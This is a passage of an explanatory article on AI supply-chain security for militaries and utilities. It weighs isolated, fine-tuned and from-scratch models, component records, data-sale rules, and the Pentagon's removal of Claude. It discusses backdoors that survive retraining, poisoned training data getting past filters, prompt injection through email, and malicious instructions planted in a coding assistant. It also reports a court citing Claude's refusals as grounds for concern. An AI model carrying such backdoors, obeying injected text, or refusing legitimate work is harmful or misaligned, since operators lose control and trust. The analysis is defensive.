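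Trump gave a different reason for refusing to slow down. He told reporters in September that the United States was "leading by at least a year" and would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In the race model, a large lead is a reason for more caution, because the leader can take full precautions and still win. If Trump's estimate is right, the United States could spend three months testing a system and still be at least nine months ahead.

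## Would separate government models remove the risk?

Even with three more months to test a commercial model, a government would still not know everything its developer had trained it on. Partly for that reason, Khlaaf and colleagues suggested separating military AI from commercial models. The same reasoning could apply to AI used in a power grid.

An agency could separate itself from commercial AI to different degrees. It could run a company's finished model on an isolated network, fine-tune a commercial or open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own records, or train a model from scratch on data with a documented origin. Only training from scratch avoids inheriting a commercial model's unknown history. In 2024 some companies were instead offering models pre-trained on commercial data to the military, according to the AI Now Institute's *Researchers Sound Alarm on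 Dual-Use AI for Defense*.

The table shows how each option affects sabotage through training data, leaks of sensitive data, and unreliable behaviour, which includes brittleness and prompt injection.

| Option | Poisoned training data | Leaks of sensitive data | Unreliable behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model on an isolated network | No change | Supplier no longer sees prompts and files, but insiders may see too much | Same model, though a hijacked agent can't reach the internet |
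| Commercial or open-weight model fine-tuned by government | A backdoor in the original may survive | Adds the agency's records to the weights | Often better on familiar tasks, still weak on unfamiliar or hostile inputs |
| Model built from scratch on traced data | Fewer ways in for outsiders, but insiders and bad sources remain | Can leave out the public's personal data, but may leak any secrets it learns | Not cured, and the model is probably less capable |

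Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that military-exclusive models "would not remediate against the inaccuracies" of neural networks, and that attackers could still extract data by observing a model's outputs. The Air Force supplied the training data for its target-recognition program, which still failed about three times in four when conditions changed. Protection against sabotage is therefore the main security argument for building a separate model.

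### What isolation and fine-tuning leave in place

An isolated network has no connection to the internet, so staff have to carry in each new version of the model. The supplier can't read the agency's questions, and a hijacked agent can't send passwords to an outside website. But isolation doesn't change the model's weights. If they contain a backdoor, staff could set it off by loading a document that contains the trigger.

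Restricting a model's connections also makes it less useful. The official who told Vincent that 20 minutes' work at home took four hours on government systems was describing GenAI.mil, which is not even a classified system. The official couldn't build agents there, connect the AI to other software or use it in an email inbox. The twelvefold slowdown is one person's estimate, and some of it may be worth accepting, because an assistant that reads an inbox is exposed to prompt injection by anyone who can send an email.

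Fine-tuning puts the agency's records into the model's weights, which is also the objection to the Pentagon's plan to train on classified data. And it may not remove sabotage, since the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents survived three stages of clean training.

Open weights give a government more control. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a think-tank paper from about 2024, points out that the military could run an open model on its own machines without having to certify the original developer. Engineers could also examine the weights when something goes wrong. However, CSIS counts a model as open if its weights are widely available, so the developer may still keep the training data secret. An adversary can also download the same model and practise attacks on it in private.

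### The price of building from scratch

A government could afford to train a model that was large by 2024 standards. Meta reported using about 31 million processor-hours that year to train Llama 3.1 405B. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, the final training run would have cost about $77 million, not counting staff, failed experiments or data preparation. Anthropic's Pentagon contract alone was worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

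Staying at the frontier would cost far more. According to CSIS, industry leaders had already spent tens of billions of dollars developing and deploying their models. A government would also have to keep paying, because a model that is competitive when training begins may be out of date by the time staff have tested it.

Traced data is also scarce. The 53 million pages of public nuclear documents that Atomic Canyon collected would come to about 35 billion tokens if each page held 500 words. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, about 430 times as many. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the nuclear documents would be enough for a model with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

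Governments could add openly licensed text. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of it in *The Common Pile v0.1*, including books, research papers and computer code. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters on the collection, and these performed about as well as Meta's models of the same size from 2023. That put them about two years behind when they appeared, and they were much smaller than the leading commercial models. The researchers chose the text for its licences, so a security agency would still have to decide which authors to trust.

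A narrow model is much easier to build this way. A grid company can train a demand forecaster on its own meter readings and weather records, and can know which instrument produced each number. Khlaaf and colleagues note that models built for one military purpose can outperform general ones at it. The case for separation is strongest where AI controls equipment, since a narrow model is often enough for that job. It is weaker for an office assistant, which needs broad knowledge of language and can do less damage.

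### Keeping records of data and components

The most practical way to start making AI systems traceable is with a component list, sometimes called an AI bill of materials. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for listing software components, can also describe models and data sets.

Suppose a utility buys an alarm assistant. The assistant's component list might include the original model and version, the data used for fine-tuning, any adapters and the supporting software. Each downloadable file would have a digital fingerprint. If researchers later find a backdoor in one of the adapters, the utility can search its lists to find which control rooms use that adapter and withdraw it the same day. Without the lists, the utility would have to ask every vendor, and some vendors might not know.

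A fingerprint shows that the utility received the file on the list, but not that the file is harmless or that the developer trained the model only on the data it declared. An inspector could repeat the training and compare the results, but that might cost as much as the first run, and small differences in how processors carry out the calculations can produce different weights. Tests for memorized text may expose a data set that the developer didn't declare, but they can't prove that it declared everything.

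Complete records would not make the data trustworthy either. Dolma 3 is an open collection that researchers can inspect, yet Graf and colleagues showed that planted comments could get through its filters. A collection of 15 trillion tokens contains 15 billion documents if they average 1,000 tokens each. Reading them all at one a minute would take 125,000 people a year of full-time work. If 250 of the documents were poisoned, a random check of 10,000 would have about a one in 6,000 chance of finding any of them.

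The people who score a model's answers are even harder to document. A record can give each worker's name and every score they entered, but it can't show whether a low score was honest. Traceability can help investigators find the source of a problem and limit the damage. It can't guarantee that nobody has compromised any part of development, though Khlaaf and colleagues say it is needed for that guarantee.

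### Limits on selling personal data

A separate military model would not stop a foreign intelligence service from using a commercial one to study a country's citizens. Limits on the sale of personal data address that danger more directly. A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 prohibits American companies from selling certain data in bulk to buyers linked to countries such as China and Russia. The ban applies to precise location data from more than 1,000 devices and to health or financial records of more than 10,000 people. It also covers some data about government staff and sensitive sites in any quantity.

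The rule partly addresses the objection in *Mind the Gap* that restrictions on data did not extend to models trained on it. In one of the rule's examples, a company sells worldwide access to a chatbot that can reproduce the bulk health records it was trained on. Selling access to a prohibited buyer is illegal if the company knew, or should have known, that the chatbot could do this. This is hard to prove, because a company that has never looked for such leaks can truthfully say it has found none.

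The rule also leaves other routes open. It mainly covers commercial deals and exempts much information that is already public, so it won't keep most scraped web pages out of training data. American sellers must make other foreign buyers promise not to resell the data to prohibited countries, but they can't reliably tell whether a buyer has copied it. *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (Massey, 2025) describes a similar weakness in American investment controls, which apply to transactions, while anyone can download an open-source model without one.

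Privacy law may not be a better tool. Stanford's *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* calls existing frameworks, including the EU's, fundamentally incompatible with how developers build these models. For example, a legal right to have a record deleted is hard to apply to a model's weights.

### When the Pentagon stopped using Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows what isolation can and can't do, because Claude was already running on classified systems. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant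 supply-chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

The Pentagon argued that Anthropic might sabotage its systems. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, a forum post about the case, reports sworn testimony from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He said Claude ran on a system with no remote access or kill switch, and that Anthropic could not update it without the Pentagon's knowledge and action. By August the government had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic had secret access. The *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026) treats the lack of access as undisputed and records the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

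In that order, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude under a different law. Both rulings can stand because the appeals court read its law as not requiring the government to show that a supplier had a bad motive. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

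The appeals court was concerned with how the model might behave. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also objected that a possible military operation would break its terms. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to prevent work the Pentagon considered necessary.

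Isolation can stop a supplier from changing a model remotely, but any commercial supplier's model still has the restrictions its developer trained into it, and the next version may have different ones. During the hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon can choose a supplier whose terms it prefers, but it still cannot predict everything the model might refuse to do.

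Replacing Claude also took longer than planned. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Hegseth set a six-month deadline for phasing out Anthropic's products, but the Pentagon did not announce that it had stopped using them until October. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites people who said staff were still using Claude a week earlier, including for operations against Iran. The BBC's sources described continued use through Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Emil Michael's statement to Vincent in September that all the work on Maven had moved to other models "months ago".

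Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official, told the BBC the delay showed that these models are "not just plug and play". A replacement may respond differently to the same prompt, so engineers have to adjust and retest the software around it. An operator that can't tolerate a gap of several months needs either a second model it has already tested or a way to work without AI.

### Several suppliers can share one flaw

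Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. Having several suppliers protects an agency if one withdraws, raises its prices or falls behind, but gives less protection against flaws their models share.

*The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns that a handful of companies build most foundation models from substantially overlapping training data. Like layered safeguards, several models help most when they fail for different reasons. If three models each miss 10 per cent of attacks, and half of each model's misses come from one flaw they share, at least one attack in 20 will get past all three, compared with one in 1,000 if their mistakes were unrelated.

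Suppliers can also spread a flaw through updates. ARI describes how an attacker put malicious instructions into Amazon's official coding assistant in July 2025. The assistant had 964,000 installations, and the code failed to run only because the attacker made a syntax error. An isolated network would not necessarily have kept the code out, because staff there also install official updates.

ARI wants the president to designate AI as its own critical infrastructure sector. A lead agency could then collect incident reports, identify the companies that most others depend on and help set security standards. This would help utilities that can't investigate their suppliers themselves. It would not create more suppliers, though, and strict standards could make it harder for small suppliers to compete.

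Open-weight models offer a more direct way to reduce dependence. Nobody can remotely withdraw a model that an agency has already downloaded, and rival contractors can compete to maintain it. CSIS compares this with the US Army's choice of a new assault aircraft. The Army rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper because it did not fully meet the requirements for open designs, and chose a company that would hand over the technical data needed for maintenance. CSIS calls its evidence on AI preliminary and asks for studies of the actual costs.

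A government that built its own model could become just as dependent on it. It might be able to afford only one large model trained on traced data, and if the whole military and every utility used that model, a single flaw would affect them all. Smaller models for particular jobs would avoid some of this danger. They would also let a utility replace its demand forecaster without changing the software that protects its power lines.
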